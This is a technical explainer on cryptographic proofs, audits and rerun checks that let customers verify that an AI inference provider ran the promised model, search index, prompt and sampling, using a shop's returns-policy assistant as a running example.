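The proof establishes only that the page was in the model's input. Readers can easily infer more, so it helps to separate four claims and the evidence each needs.

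| Claim | Evidence that would establish it | With last year's page |
|---|---|---|
| The text was in the model's input | an inference proof over the whole token sequence | true |
| The text came from a particular collection | a match with the collection's published root | true, if the collection still contains the old page |
| The search returned the right text from that collection | a proof of the search, or a repeat of it | true, if the old page is the best match for the question |
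| What the text says is true | confirmation from the shop that the policy is in force | false |

The choice of retrieved text can change a model's answers a great deal. *Atlas* (Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues, 2026) tests a verifiable search in a question-answering system, using the same setup and answering model (Qwen2-7B) as an earlier system, VeriRAG. It scores the answers by F1, which measures how well their words match a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, VeriRAG scored 46.9, while the new search scored 60.3 in a fast configuration and 73.6 in the most thorough one. A proof that covered only the model's computation would be equally valid for the answers behind all three scores. The test measured accuracy, so it doesn't show whether different documents would also change what the model refuses to do.

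### From a page to a collection

The shop can tie a page to a collection by putting all its pages into a hash tree, as providers do with weights, and signing the root. The provider then sends the page with the hashes that connect it to the root.

This shows that the page is in the collection, but not why the provider picked it. A provider that wanted to hide the rule about store credit could supply the shop's page on delivery times, which is also in the collection. The customer also needs evidence about the search.

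### What counts as the right result

Search programs of this kind usually compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes for the question and for each page. Texts with similar meanings should get similar numbers. Suppose each embedding has only two numbers: (3, 4) for the question, (2, 6) for the current policy and (4, 5) for last year's. The squared distance from the question is 1 + 4 = 5 for the current policy and 1 + 1 = 2 for last year's. If the shop never deleted the old page, a correct search for the closest page returns the outdated policy.

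Comparing the question with every page would take too long in a large collection, so many systems use HNSW, which links each embedding to nearby ones in a graph. The search starts at a fixed entry point, measures the distance from the question to each linked embedding, and continues from the closest one while keeping a shortlist of the best matches so far. It stops when the shortlist is full and the closest unexplored candidate is farther from the question than everything on it.

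The search visits only a small part of the collection and can miss the closest matching page. The correct result therefore has to be defined as whatever the agreed method returns from the agreed index (the embeddings and their links). Avramov and colleagues treat finding the closest match for 90% of questions as a standard target, so even a correctly run search with a valid proof may miss it for one question in ten.

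### Repeating the search or proving it

*Authenticated Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Outsourced Vector Databases* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets the customer repeat a search on the part of the index the search visited. The owner of the collection builds the index and signs a root, and an untrusted host answers queries. In the basic version, the host sends every embedding it compared, with hashes that link them to the signed root. For one search over 999,000 texts, with 3,072 numbers per embedding, the host had to send 77.6 MB, 93% of it embeddings.

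Zhou and colleagues avoid sending the embeddings by splitting the distance into parts. For an embedding x and a question q, the squared distance is

|x|² + |q|² − 2⟨x, q⟩

where |x|² is the sum of the squares of x's numbers and ⟨x, q⟩ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching numbers. For last year's policy this gives 41 + 25 − 2 × 32 = 2, as before. The customer knows q, and the signed tree contains the length of x and a short commitment to it. The host only has to supply the inner product, 32, and prove that it is correct for the committed x. By combining the embeddings with random factors, much like the rows in the earlier matrix check, the host can prove all the inner products at once.

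Over a 40-megabit connection, the whole process, including the customer's check, took 0.63 seconds, compared with 16.7 seconds for an earlier method. Zhou and colleagues tested collections of up to 200 million embeddings. Building the index and its tree took on average 5.5 times as long as with the earlier method, but the owner builds them only once per version.

The scheme assumes that the owner of the index is honest. A shop can use it to check whether its provider cut searches short to save money, but it doesn't protect shoppers from a shop that built a misleading index. The customer also sees which entries link to which, and a company with a private collection may not want to reveal those links.

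Avramov and colleagues hide the index behind a zero-knowledge proof. The provider commits to the embeddings and the links, and the proof establishes that the public result R is what the search returns for the public question q on the committed index G:

R = HNSW-Search(G, q), and the published commitment opens to G

The proof covers every step of such a search because there is no quicker way to check the result. It shows that the provider used each entry's complete list of links, calculated the distances correctly and continued from the closest unexplored candidate. It also checks the program's record of entries already seen, requiring each one to have appeared at an earlier step. Otherwise a provider could keep the current policy page off the shortlist by marking it as seen before the search reached it.

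The provider prepares lookup tables when it commits to the index. After that, the computation needed for a proof depends on the length of the search, which grows slowly as the collection grows. On a 96-core machine, Avramov and colleagues proved a search of one million embeddings in 0.80 seconds and a search of 100 million in 1.98 seconds. Each proof was 16.5 kB, and checking it took at most 71 milliseconds.

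Those embeddings had only 128 numbers each. With 960 numbers and a more thorough search, a proof took 36.66 seconds. In the question-answering test, the most thorough configuration took 13.3 seconds per question. Compressing the embeddings to 128 numbers cut this to 4.3 seconds but lowered F1 by 3.5 to 6.1 points. FlashProve takes a similar time to prove 1,000 tokens, so proving the search probably wouldn't take up most of the total proving time.

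*V3DB* (Qiu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler index that sorts the embeddings into clusters and searches only the clusters nearest to the question. The provider makes a proof only when a customer challenges a result, which saves work if challenges are rare. However, the provider would have to keep old versions of the index for as long as customers can challenge answers based on them. The cluster method is also less accurate. On the same one million embeddings, it ranked the closest match first for only 45 to 50% of questions.

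| | Zhou and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues | Avramov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check | customer repeats the search | proof on request | proof |
| Index stays hidden | no | yes | yes |
| Largest collection in the timing tests | 200 million | 1 million | 100 million |
| Time for about a million entries | 0.63 seconds, including transfer and checking | from about 6.7 seconds to prove | 0.80 seconds to prove |

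The times come from different machines and embeddings of different sizes, and the searches differ in accuracy, so the times allow only a rough comparison.

### Gaps on either side of the search

These proofs begin with an embedding of the question, but Qiu and colleagues' proof does not cover the model that computes it. A provider could therefore use the embedding of a different question, such as "How long does delivery take?", and correctly prove that the delivery page is the closest match. If the embedding model is public, the customer can prevent this by computing the embedding. Otherwise the provider has to prove that computation too, with methods like those used for the language model.

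The index can also be misleading from the start. The proof from Avramov and colleagues guarantees that the committed index was searched correctly, but not that the index represents the pages well. A provider could give the store-credit page an embedding far from any question about returns, or leave out every link that leads to it. Every search would then miss the page and still produce a valid proof. Avramov and colleagues say that existing techniques can prove that an index is well formed. An auditor with access to the pages could also rebuild the index and compare its root with the committed one, if the program that builds the index always gives the same result.

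Avramov and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both commit to identifiers and embeddings, but not to the text itself. The provider could also return the correct identifier with altered text, unless the commitment includes a hash of each page. Qiu and colleagues' tree could store this hash, because every entry has a field for arbitrary application data.

Finally, the text the model received has to match the text the search returned. If both are public, the customer can compare them. If the text is hidden, the search proof and the inference proof must refer to the same commitment. Avramov and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of proof, but their experiments measure only the overhead of proving the search.

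### When the collection changes

Adding a page or editing a single word changes the collection's root. In Qiu and colleagues' design, the provider rebuilds the index and publishes a new commitment after an update, and each proof is valid only for one version of the collection. They leave it to the application to determine which version is current, and suggest signed bulletins or transparency logs (public lists that the operator can only add to).

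Without such a rule, the provider could keep using last year's root. The old policy page is in last year's collection, the search of that collection is correct, and the shop did sign the root, so a customer who accepts any root with the shop's signature would accept the 45-day answer. The bulletin therefore needs a date, and customers need to reject bulletins older than some maximum age. If they accept only roots signed within the past 24 hours, the shop has to sign its root every day, even when the collection hasn't changed.

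Some delay remains because the index takes time to rebuild. Qiu and colleagues took 11 to 59 minutes to build one for 8.8 million passages, depending on its settings. If the shop changes its policy at noon and publishes the new root at one o'clock, answers given during that hour can be out of date and still verify against the newest root. This seems acceptable for a returns policy but not for stock levels or prices that change every minute.

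An index with a fresh root can still contain old pages. The shop could record in each entry the dates when the page applies and require the search to skip expired entries. The proof would then show that the page was marked as valid on the day of the request, but the answer would still be wrong if the shop had entered the wrong dates.

### Evidence from websites and tools

When a model searches the open web, the provider has no fixed collection of documents to commit to. The most direct evidence for a web page would be the website's signature over its text, address and date. Anyone could check that signature later, however many companies had handled the page. But web pages rarely come with such signatures.

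TLS, the cryptographic protocol that protects web connections, doesn't by itself let a provider prove to others what a website sent. At the start of a connection, the website proves its identity to the visitor's computer. The two sides then protect the page with keys that they both hold. A provider that downloaded the shop's policy page could use those keys to make a convincing record of a page that the shop never sent, so its record of the connection isn't evidence to anyone else.

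The provider can get around this by sharing its side of the connection with an independent notary. Each holds part of the keys, so the provider can't forge the website's messages alone. The notary signs a commitment to the traffic, and the provider can later reveal the page while keeping private details such as passwords hidden. The website doesn't have to change anything. The customer has to trust that the notary and the provider aren't colluding, and the joint computation makes the connection slower.

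Either method shows that a particular website returned a particular text at a particular time. The provider could still load ten pages and give the model only the one the provider prefers. The website could also serve different pages to different visitors, or be wrong. To limit the provider's choice, the proof would also have to cover the search that led to the page.

A tool can provide similar evidence. The shop's order system could sign each result together with the order number, the time and a nonce from the request, which would stop the provider from using an old result or one for another order. If the provider runs the tool itself, the signature adds little, because the customer would still have to trust the provider to report the result honestly.

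### Tool results in Song's proofs

Song covers the model's part of a tool call but not the tool's. When the model calls a search tool, it generates the search terms as ordinary tokens, and the sampling rule applies to them. The search result then enters the proof as hidden witness data. The template determines where the result goes in the input, but nothing outside the proof confirms its content, and Song explicitly excludes the result's truth from the guarantee.

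If the provider runs the search tool, it could therefore replace the policy page with "The shop makes no exceptions after 30 days." The model would probably repeat this to the shopper, and the proof would still be valid. The model's request for the returns policy would be genuine, which could make the false answer look better supported than it is.

The proof offers some protection against a provider that saves money by skipping part of a long result. Song's accounting counts the computation for tool results in full, even for text that an earlier proof covered. This protection is subject to the same thresholds as the rest of the model's arithmetic.

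To check the content, Song could add the root of the shop's collection to the public statement, which currently has no entry for one, and require each search result to match it. If the shop ran the search and sent the page with its request, the shop could presumably check the proof but the shopper couldn't, as with system prompts sent that way.

### Earlier turns in a conversation

A shopper who has heard about store credit might then ask, "What if I've already opened it?" The model needs the earlier exchange to know what "it" refers to. The model may also need text the shopper never saw, such as hidden reasoning. Some APIs encrypt this text and return it to the customer, whose program sends it back with the next message.

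The provider might shorten the history to save computation, or lose part of it through a fault. In Solberg's system the client can notice this because the whole history is in the public token sequence. Song keeps the hidden part secret and links each turn to the one before by a short public value called an anchor. Leaving out a version number and a fixed label, the anchor after turn i is

A_i = H(model_id, session, i, A_{i−1}, H(x_i), H(y_i), H(h_i), r_i)

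where H is a hash function, x_i is the request, y_i is the reply and h_i is the hidden history that later turns will need. The random value r_i prevents anyone from testing guesses about the hidden history against the anchor. The server sends the anchor and the encrypted history in an envelope around the reply. The hash covers only the reply itself, since an anchor can't include its own hash.

The proof for the next turn opens the previous anchor and checks the session, the turn number and the hashes of the history. It also checks that the model's input contains the hidden history exactly as the template requires. If the provider dropped the reasoning from the first turn, the remaining history would no longer match H(h_1). If the provider changed the first reply from "store credit until day 60" to "store credit until day 50", the reply would no longer match H(y_1). Either change would prevent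 the provider from making a valid proof for the second turn. But the chain would also preserve a false search result from the first turn if later turns need it.

Each proof checks only one link, so an auditor who wants to verify a whole conversation needs the proofs for all its turns, in order. Song's proof for the 0.6-billion-parameter model is 8 MiB. At that size, the proofs for a 20-turn conversation total 160 MiB.

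The chain can't show by itself which anchor is the latest. Suppose the shopper says in turn 3 that the box is open, and the provider then restores the conversation from a copy saved after turn 2. The next reply continues from A₂, so it is generated without the message about the open box. Its proof is still valid because A₂ is a genuine anchor. The provider could also continue the conversation one way on the shopper's phone and another way on their laptop, with valid proofs for both.

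Song therefore requires the client to store its latest verified anchor and compare it with the previous anchor named in each new proof. A client that holds A₃ would reject a reply that continues from A₂. A web page that loses the anchor when the shopper reloads it can't make this comparison. Two devices have to share their latest anchors to detect a split.

Slow proofs complicate this because the server makes each proof in the background after it sends the reply. If each proof takes 450 seconds, a shopper who types a new question every 30 seconds could be 15 turns ahead of the latest verified anchor. The client would have to keep the unverified anchors too and check them as the proofs arrive, and by then the shopper may have acted on the answers.

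## Which model calls and which replies a proof covers

Routers, classifiers and models that summarize hidden reasoning may also process the conversation between the shopper and the assistant. In a long conversation, another model may replace the early turns with a short summary so that the input still fits in the assistant's context window. Developers call this compaction.

Song would cover text from these models by giving each one a separate identifier. Otherwise, any of them can change what the shopper reads without affecting the main model's proof. If the compaction model drops the message about the opened box, the main model may offer store credit for an item that no longer qualifies. If the summarizer writes "I checked the rule on unopened items", the shopper can't tell whether the hidden reasoning mentions that rule.

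In Song's design, the public code permits an empty reply when an input classifier blocks a request. That code doesn't prove that the classifier ran, so the provider could return an empty reply to any question it didn't want to answer.

Routing is easier to check, because the public statement contains the identifier of the model that answered. A shopper who expects the large model's identifier will notice if the small model's appears instead. But if the provider sells an automatic mode that chooses between the two, either identifier is acceptable, so the provider could send every question to the small model.

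The draft model in speculative decoding does not need its own proof, because the main proof covers the large model's check of every drafted token.

### Joining separately proved calls

Suppose the provider commits to a classifier, a main model and a summarizer, and attaches a valid proof for each to its reply to a shopper. The classifier's proof might be for an unrelated question, such as "What are your opening hours?", and the summarizer's might be for reasoning from another customer's conversation. Each proof is correct, but together they don't establish how the shopper's reply was produced.

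The provider therefore also has to prove that the calls used the same data. The customer can compare visible text, but for hidden reasoning h, both proofs have to use one commitment c:

- main model: x produces h and the reply y, and c opens to h
- summarizer: h produces the summary, and c opens to h

If the summarizer had read different reasoning, the provider could not open c to it.

The proof also has to cover the rule that connects the calls. Suppose the service blocks questions with a risk score above 0.8. The provider could prove that the classifier gave a question 0.3 and still block it, unless the relation being proved requires a question with that score to reach the main model.

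Even then, the provider could run the summarizer ten times with different seeds and use only the summary it prefers, so the statement has to specify the number and order of calls for each request. Song's statement has a single model identifier and no entry for other calls. The records of accepted calls that Du and colleagues use for billing could help an auditor count the calls, if the companies involved didn't agree on a false record.

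### Proofs made after the reply

If Song's system makes a proof after the reply, the proof shows that the provider holds a record of a computation that follows the rules and leads to this reply. It doesn't show when or on which machine the computation ran. Similarly, an integer replay in Lim and Yong's system isn't evidence that an earlier floating-point run took place.

For example, the provider could answer the shopper with a small model and, if the shopper then asked for a proof, run the committed large model over the finished text. At temperature 0, the proof would succeed if every token was the large model's first choice, in which case the shopper would have received exactly what the large model would have written. Song accepts this case as a form of speculative decoding and argues that it saves no computation, because producing the record afterwards takes at least as much computation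 as honest inference.

That argument works only if the provider makes a proof for every reply. If the provider makes proofs only when customers ask, it doesn't have to run the large model for anyone else.

A proof made after the reply is sent has to match the reply the customer already has. Lim and Yong simulated a service that returned twelve answers in three groups and proved each group afterwards. In the last group, the simulated provider changed the first token of a published answer after making the proof, and the verifier rejected the group.

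### Old replies and fresh nonces

The client's nonce prevents a provider from answering a repeated question with a stored reply and its old proof. In Song's design, the nonce is a number of at least 128 bits in the public statement, so an old proof applies to a different statement. The client's program has to store the nonce it sent and reject any proof that contains a different one.

The nonce doesn't stop the provider from returning the stored text with a new proof. At temperature 0, each input has only one correct reply, so the stored text is still correct if the policy page and the rest of the input haven't changed. At temperature 0.7, the random draws in Song's and Solberg's designs change with each request, so an old reply would usually break the sampling rule.

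A nonce shows only the person who chose it that a proof is new. If the shopper later presents the proof in a dispute, a court can't tell from the nonce alone when the shopper chose it. Lim and Yong point out that a third party needs authenticated evidence of the exchange.

### Replies without a proof

A valid proof for one reply is no evidence about any other reply. Suppose a service answers a million requests a day, and customers tell the provider in advance which 10,000 need proofs. The provider can run the committed model for those 10,000 and a cheaper one for the other 990,000, and every proof will be valid. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions a related trick called fairwashing, in which a provider gives users a biased model and switches to an unbiased one during an audit.

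If the provider promises a proof for every reply, customers can treat a missing one as a warning. The provider might blame a crash, so Song requires it to release proofs at fixed deadlines. If a crash or hardware fault prevents a proof, the provider must publish an outage that applies to all customers in the affected group, and may not let a single request fail quietly. Song aims for an honest service to miss at most about one proof in a million, assuming the provider reserves enough machines and keeps several copies of each record. Someone still has to count the outages, because the provider writes the log.

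### Random audits

A provider can't limit honest computation to the requests it must prove if it learns which those are only after answering. IMMACULATE, the auditing system from Guo and colleagues, relies on this. The provider first publishes a commitment to a reference version of its model that computes at full precision. For every request, it runs its ordinary server and returns the reply, the token count and a commitment to the logits used to choose each token. The auditor sends questions as an ordinary user and reveals its identity only after receiving these. The provider then has to prove how far the committed logits are from the reference model's.

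The reference model might choose a different token early on, after which the two texts would have little in common. The proof therefore makes it follow the tokens of the original reply and compares the probabilities at each step. The main measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. If the server gave the shop's three possible tokens probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the reference model gave them 0.600, 0.300 and 0.100, the distance would be

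(0.065 + 0.055 + 0.010) / 2 = 0.065

The auditor flags a reply if too many of its tokens exceed a set distance. Guo and colleagues tested this rule on questions about mathematics and general knowledge. Distances above 0.1 were rare on honest servers and much more common on servers that cut costs.

| Claimed model | Honest 16-bit server | 8-bit server | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 0.017% of tokens | 1.7% | 11% |
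| Qwen3-32B | 0.17% of tokens | 4.8% | 28% |

With the limits that Guo and colleagues chose, an audit flagged 1.3 to 10.3% of replies from 8-bit servers and 42 to 99% of replies from smaller models, depending on the model and the questions. It flagged no honest replies, but there were too few replies to measure the rate of false alarms directly. Guo and colleagues instead estimated it at below one in 100,000 by fitting a curve to the largest honest distances.

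A low detection rate can be enough if the provider cheats often. If it cheats on 10% of requests and an audit catches 1% of those, each audit has a 0.1% chance of detecting cheating. The chance that 3,000 audits all miss it is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. For a service with billions of requests, 3,000 proofs add very little computation, even though each took 400 to 900 times as long as the original inference. Recording and committing to the logits slowed the servers by at most 1%.

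These tests used evidence from a protected area of an Intel processor instead of a cryptographic proof. The timing figures are therefore for a method that requires trusting the chip, and a cryptographic proof would probably be slower.

The method also assumes that the provider wants to save money and cheats on at least a tenth of requests. If it cheated on one request in 1,000, the auditor would need about 300,000 audits to have the same chance of catching it. A provider that altered only the replies to one shopper would almost certainly escape detection. Guo and colleagues argue that forging the logits wouldn't help a provider on a fixed budget, because if it could compute values closer to the reference, it could also serve a better model. This argument doesn't apply to a provider that is willing to pay for the full computation to change a word.

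The provider must also be unable to recognize the auditor. A provider could easily learn to spot the test questions, which came from public collections such as GSM8K, so a real auditor would need questions like those ordinary customers ask.

### Checking part of one computation

Auditors can also reduce the work by checking only part of each run. Lim and Yong divide a run of Llama-2-70B into 163 chunks, most of them about half a layer long. The provider commits to the values at every boundary between chunks. It then proves three randomly chosen chunks, plus the first and last chunks, which connect the run to the prompt and the answer.

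That leaves 161 chunks that may or may not come up. If one of them is wrong, the three random picks include it with probability 3/161, or about 1.9%. In general, with M chunks to choose from, b wrong ones and s picks, the probability of missing every wrong chunk is

C(M − b, s) / C(M, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from n. With eight wrong chunks and 20 picks, the check finds at least one about 66% of the time.

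One wrong chunk can change the whole reply. The provider could invent the values at a boundary in the middle of the model and compute every later chunk correctly from them. Only the chunk before that boundary would be wrong, and the proofs at both ends of the model would be valid.

Proving only some of the chunks saves substantial time but reduces coverage even more. On TinyLlama, proving seven of 47 chunks took 22% as long as proving them all, and the five random picks would find a single wrong chunk 11% of the time. Repeated audits help if the provider keeps making the same change. For the 70-billion-parameter model, 37 independent audits give an even chance of catching one wrong chunk, and 160 give a 95% chance. Requests that share a packed proof also share its random picks, so twelve requests in one proof count as one audit.

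Auditors can check random chunks of randomly selected requests, but the probabilities multiply, so cheating is less likely to be caught. Lim and Yong calculate that with a 1.9% chance of detection, the penalty for cheating would have to be more than 53.7 times the gain to deter a provider that cares only about money. If auditors checked only a tenth of the requests, the penalty would have to be more than 537 times the gain.

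These figures hold only if the provider can't influence the picks. Many proof systems avoid an extra exchange of messages by computing the picks from a hash of the provider's commitments. The provider can then keep altering a value and recomputing the hash until the picks miss the wrong chunks. Lim and Yong tried this on GPT-2 with two wrong chunks among 25 and ten picks. A single attempt should be caught 65% of the time, but the attack needed only three attempts on average, each taking 12.5 milliseconds. They therefore want an outside party to record one set of commitments per request and supply a random value afterwards.

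### How many checks are enough

Song uses more checks, which makes retrying much less likely to succeed. If half of the computation is bad, one random check misses the bad part with probability 1/2, and k independent checks all miss it with probability 2⁻ᵏ. Song uses 105 checks, so a provider that tried 2⁶⁴ sets of random values would succeed with a probability of about 2⁻⁴¹. If an outside source supplies the randomness, Song allows for far fewer attempts and uses 51 checks.

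Song makes this number of checks separately on the computation for the input, the computation for the generated tokens, and the choice of those tokens. If all the checks were drawn from a single pool, a provider could use a cheaper model for the entire reply to a long prompt and affect only a small share of the computation being checked. With a 10,000-token prompt and a 500-token reply, the reply would account for only about 5% of the computation.

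Song's default thresholds of one half allow a provider to skip just under half of the computation in a pool, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every reply. Such a reply would rarely pass in practice, because one bad sample makes the proof fail. The chance of passing all 105 checks depends on the share of the computation or tokens that is bad.

| Bad share | Chance that all 105 checks miss it |
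|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% |
| 1% | 35% |
| 5% | 0.5% |
| 10% | about 1 in 64,000 |
| 49% | about 2⁻¹⁰² |

One changed token is 5% of a 20-token reply but only 0.1% of a 1,000-token reply. In the long reply, the provider would probably avoid detection on the first attempt. In the short one, it would need about 200 attempts on average, which may be practical if drawing new random values takes little computation.

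The share of computation counted as bad can understate how much a provider skipped. In one of Song's tests, a simulated provider skipped every second layer and recorded zeros as the inputs to the missing matrix multiplications. Zero times any weight is zero, so those multiplications passed. Only about 0.01% of the computation counted as bad, although the provider had saved 38%. Song now also counts a block of computation as bad if certain earlier blocks it depends on are bad.

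### Following one path through the model

Anchuri and colleagues use a check that requires much less computation. The server commits to the value of every neuron (a single number computed inside the model), and the customer picks one output neuron at random. The server reveals that neuron's value, the values that feed into it and the committed weights between them, so the customer can redo that one calculation. The customer then picks one of the neurons that feed into it at random and repeats the check, continuing back to the input.

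Suppose an output neuron has weights 3 and 2 and receives the values 5 and 1, so its output is 17. If the server claims 19, the calculation won't match unless the server also changes an input, for example from 1 to 2. The false value is then one layer back, and a customer who traces one of the two inputs at random has a one-in-two chance of picking it. In a layer with 4,096 neurons, the chance of picking a single altered neuron is 1 in 4,096, and the customer would need to trace about 2,800 paths for an even chance of finding it.

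The method works much better against a provider that runs a different model and commits to that model's actual values, because those values conflict with the committed weights in many places. When Anchuri and colleagues compared versions of ResNet-18, an image classifier, and of Llama-2-7B, every path they tested revealed the substitution. They also tried to forge the values in three ways, and none succeeded on any of millions of paths. They reduced proving time from minutes to milliseconds, but the proofs are somewhat larger and reveal some of the weights.

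These results don't rule out better forgeries. For language models in particular, Anchuri and colleagues warn that a provider can tamper with the output in subtler ways that checking a random path would very rarely detect. They leave protection against such a provider as an open problem.

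## Checks that rerun the model or compare its activations

In a rerun check, the verifier holds the model's weights and repeats the computation. This suits the many services that rent out models with public weights, because a customer, a rival provider or the marketplace that connects customers with providers can get the same weights.

The provider usually commits to nothing in advance. It returns a record of one run along with the reply, and the verifier compares that record with what its own copy of the model computes. The check therefore holds the provider to the verifier's version of any part of the pipeline that the verifier supplies, even without a prior commitment. The verifier needs the text to repeat the computation, whereas a cryptographic scheme can let the provider prove facts about data that stays hidden.

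### TOPLOC

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes a text. It uses the last hidden state, the list of numbers from which the model calculates its logits. For Llama 3.1 8B, storing these lists for 32 tokens would take 262 KB, so the provider keeps only the 128 largest values, once for the prompt and once for every 32 tokens of the reply. Rounding affects large values least. Small ones often arise when two nearly equal numbers cancel out, so a tiny difference can change them completely.

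The record also has to show where the values were, and storing the positions would take more space than storing the values. TOPLOC avoids storing positions by fitting a curve through the values. Suppose a hidden state is (1, 7, 0, 3, 2) and the provider keeps the two largest values, 7 at position 2 and 3 at position 4. The line y = 11 − 2x passes through both points, so the provider sends only 11 and −2. The verifier runs the model, finds its own largest values at positions 2 and 4, and reads 7 and 3 off the line. If the verifier's largest values were at positions 1 and 5, the line would give 9 and 1, which would probably not match them. With 128 values, the line becomes a polynomial with 128 coefficients, and the record takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens.

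The verifier processes the prompt and the finished reply together in one forward pass, called a prefill, which uses a GPU much more efficiently than generating the reply token by token.

It then compares the two parts of each floating-point number, the exponent (its rough size) and the mantissa (its digits). For models that run in BF16, the check fails if more than 90 of the 128 exponents differ. It also fails if the mantissas, which range from 0 to 127, have a mean difference above 10 or a median difference above 8. These limits are generous, since the worst honest runs across several GPUs and attention programs had 28 mismatched exponents and a mean mantissa difference of 6.3.

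Ong and colleagues tested four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on 2,000 prompts. The check accepted every run of the right model and rejected every run of a different one. It also rejected every run that used any of three altered system prompts, which told the model to advertise a vitamin supplement, avoid the subject of poverty, or praise tacos.

The results for precision were less clear. A 32-bit verifier rejected BF16 runs, but a BF16 verifier accepted 32-bit runs, which is harmless because the customer gets more precision than promised. Providers are more likely to save money with 8-bit arithmetic, where the margin was small. Ong and colleagues think the check may be reliable for 8-bit arithmetic only if the verifier uses the same hardware setup and attention program. Their claim of 100% accuracy therefore holds for large changes but not for 8-bit arithmetic.

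### Why a changed prompt shows up

TOPLOC detects an altered prompt without any commitment to the prompt, because attention in each layer carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. The hidden state for the last token of a reply therefore depends on everything before it.

Suppose the provider adds "Do not mention store credit" to the shop's instructions. When the shop reruns the model on the text it sent, which doesn't contain that sentence, it gets hidden states that differ from the provider's throughout the reply. The shop can detect the change without guessing what it was. It can detect changes to the policy page, the chat template and earlier turns of the conversation in the same way.

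A failed check doesn't show which part differed, however, and an honest provider that adds its own hidden instructions would fail too. The shopper can't run the check without the shop's instructions. Ong and colleagues tested only prompts that strongly steer the model, so a smaller edit, such as a different date, might still pass.

### Why activations don't show who wrote the text

Suppose the provider wants the shop's assistant to say, "There are no exceptions." It can write that sentence itself, run the correct model over it once, and record the largest activations. The verifier runs the same model over the same sentence and gets the same values, so the check passes even if the model would almost never have written it. This works because the activations depend on the text, not on how the provider chose it. *DiFR* describes such a record as proving "reconstructability" rather than "generation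 authenticity".

Ong and colleagues acknowledge a version of this that saves money, in which a small model writes the reply and the large model only reads it. *DiFR* plays down the danger, arguing that the provider still has to run the correct model. But it estimates that prefill processes three to five times as many tokens per second as ordinary generation. Reading a reply this way would then cost 20 to 33% as much as writing it, so a provider with a cheap enough small model could still save more than half of what it spends on generating replies.

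### DiFR: predicting each token from a shared seed

Token-DiFR closes this gap by checking the tokens themselves. The provider and verifier agree on a seed and a sampling program. In the main tests, the program adds a random number to each token's logit and picks the token with the highest total (the Gumbel-max method). The verifier can therefore predict which token the provider should have picked.

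In the shop's example, "Unopened", "Please" and the end token have logits of 2, 1 and 0. Suppose the temperature is 1 and the seed produces the random numbers 0.3, 1.2 and 0.1. The totals are 2.3, 2.2 and 0.1, so the verifier predicts "Unopened". It then gives the provider's token a score:

score = (ℓ_v + T × g_v) − (ℓ_c + T × g_c)

Here ℓ is a logit, g is a random number and T is the temperature. The verifier's token is v, and c is the token the provider claims to have drawn. If the two tokens match, the score is 0. If the provider returned "Please", the score is 0.1, which a rounding difference could explain. If it returned the end token, the score is 2.2, which is much harder to explain that way. A token that top-k or top-p should have excluded gets the maximum score.

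The provider and verifier picked the same token more than 98% of the time. The verifier averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with averages from honest runs.

Activation-DiFR is an alternative to TOPLOC in which the provider sends 25 to 75% less data for the same detection accuracy. The provider and the verifier each multiply the hidden state by the same random matrix to get a short list of numbers, and the verifier measures the distance between the two lists.

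The researchers tested both methods on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, with up to 512 tokens for each of 2,000 prompts. They introduced one error at a time. These are the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three. The scores allow at most 1% false alarms, and 0.5 is no better than guessing while 1 is perfect.

| Error | Tokens only, 300 tokens | Tokens only, 10,000 tokens | Activations, 16 tokens |
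|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stored attention values compressed to 8 bits | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Comparing activations detected both kinds of compression within 16 tokens but was almost useless against the two sampling errors, as expected from the argument about who wrote the text. Comparing tokens detected a wrong seed quickly but missed the small temperature change, because the honest runs came from different machines and varied too much. When the verifier used the same type of GPU and the same software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the temperature change. For the two smaller models, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect all four errors, even with different machines.

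The team also simulated a bug like the one at Anthropic. For 1% of tokens, the server ignored the logits and picked among the top few with equal probability. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the plain average failed to detect the bug when the server chose between the top two tokens. An average of only the largest scores detected it within 10,000 tokens, or about 500 replies as short as the shop's.

A single altered token is harder to judge. In honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B, only about one token in 10,000 scored above 1.9, and the verifier's settings excluded another four in 10,000. A forced end token with a score of 2.2 would therefore stand out, but one score that high is only a reason to investigate. It doesn't prove tampering, because a service that sends a million 20-token replies would also produce about 10,000 honest tokens that look just as suspicious.

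The provider must disclose its sampling program and let the client set the seed. vLLM, a popular server program, already accepts a seed with each request. Without a shared seed, a verifier can still measure how likely the model was, on average, to write each token of the reply, but a provider can defeat this check by adjusting the temperature of a compressed model until its replies give the expected average.

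At temperature 0 no seed is necessary, so anyone with the weights can test a public service. In November 2025 the team tested five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B. Groq and SiliconFlow behaved much as advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the reference. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference. The test detected a change outside the weights, but a person had to identify it. A dishonest provider could evade the test by running the proper model only for requests at temperature 0.

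### SVIP, VeriLLM and encrypted prompts

Other protocols give the weights to someone other than the customer. *SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) relies on a platform that connects customers with small computing companies. The platform jointly trains two small networks on the hidden states of one model. The provider runs the model on the prompt and uses one network to compress the hidden states to about 4 KB. The customer feeds the result to the other network, which predicts, for example, which words the prompt contained. If the prediction is right, the provider probably used the correct model.

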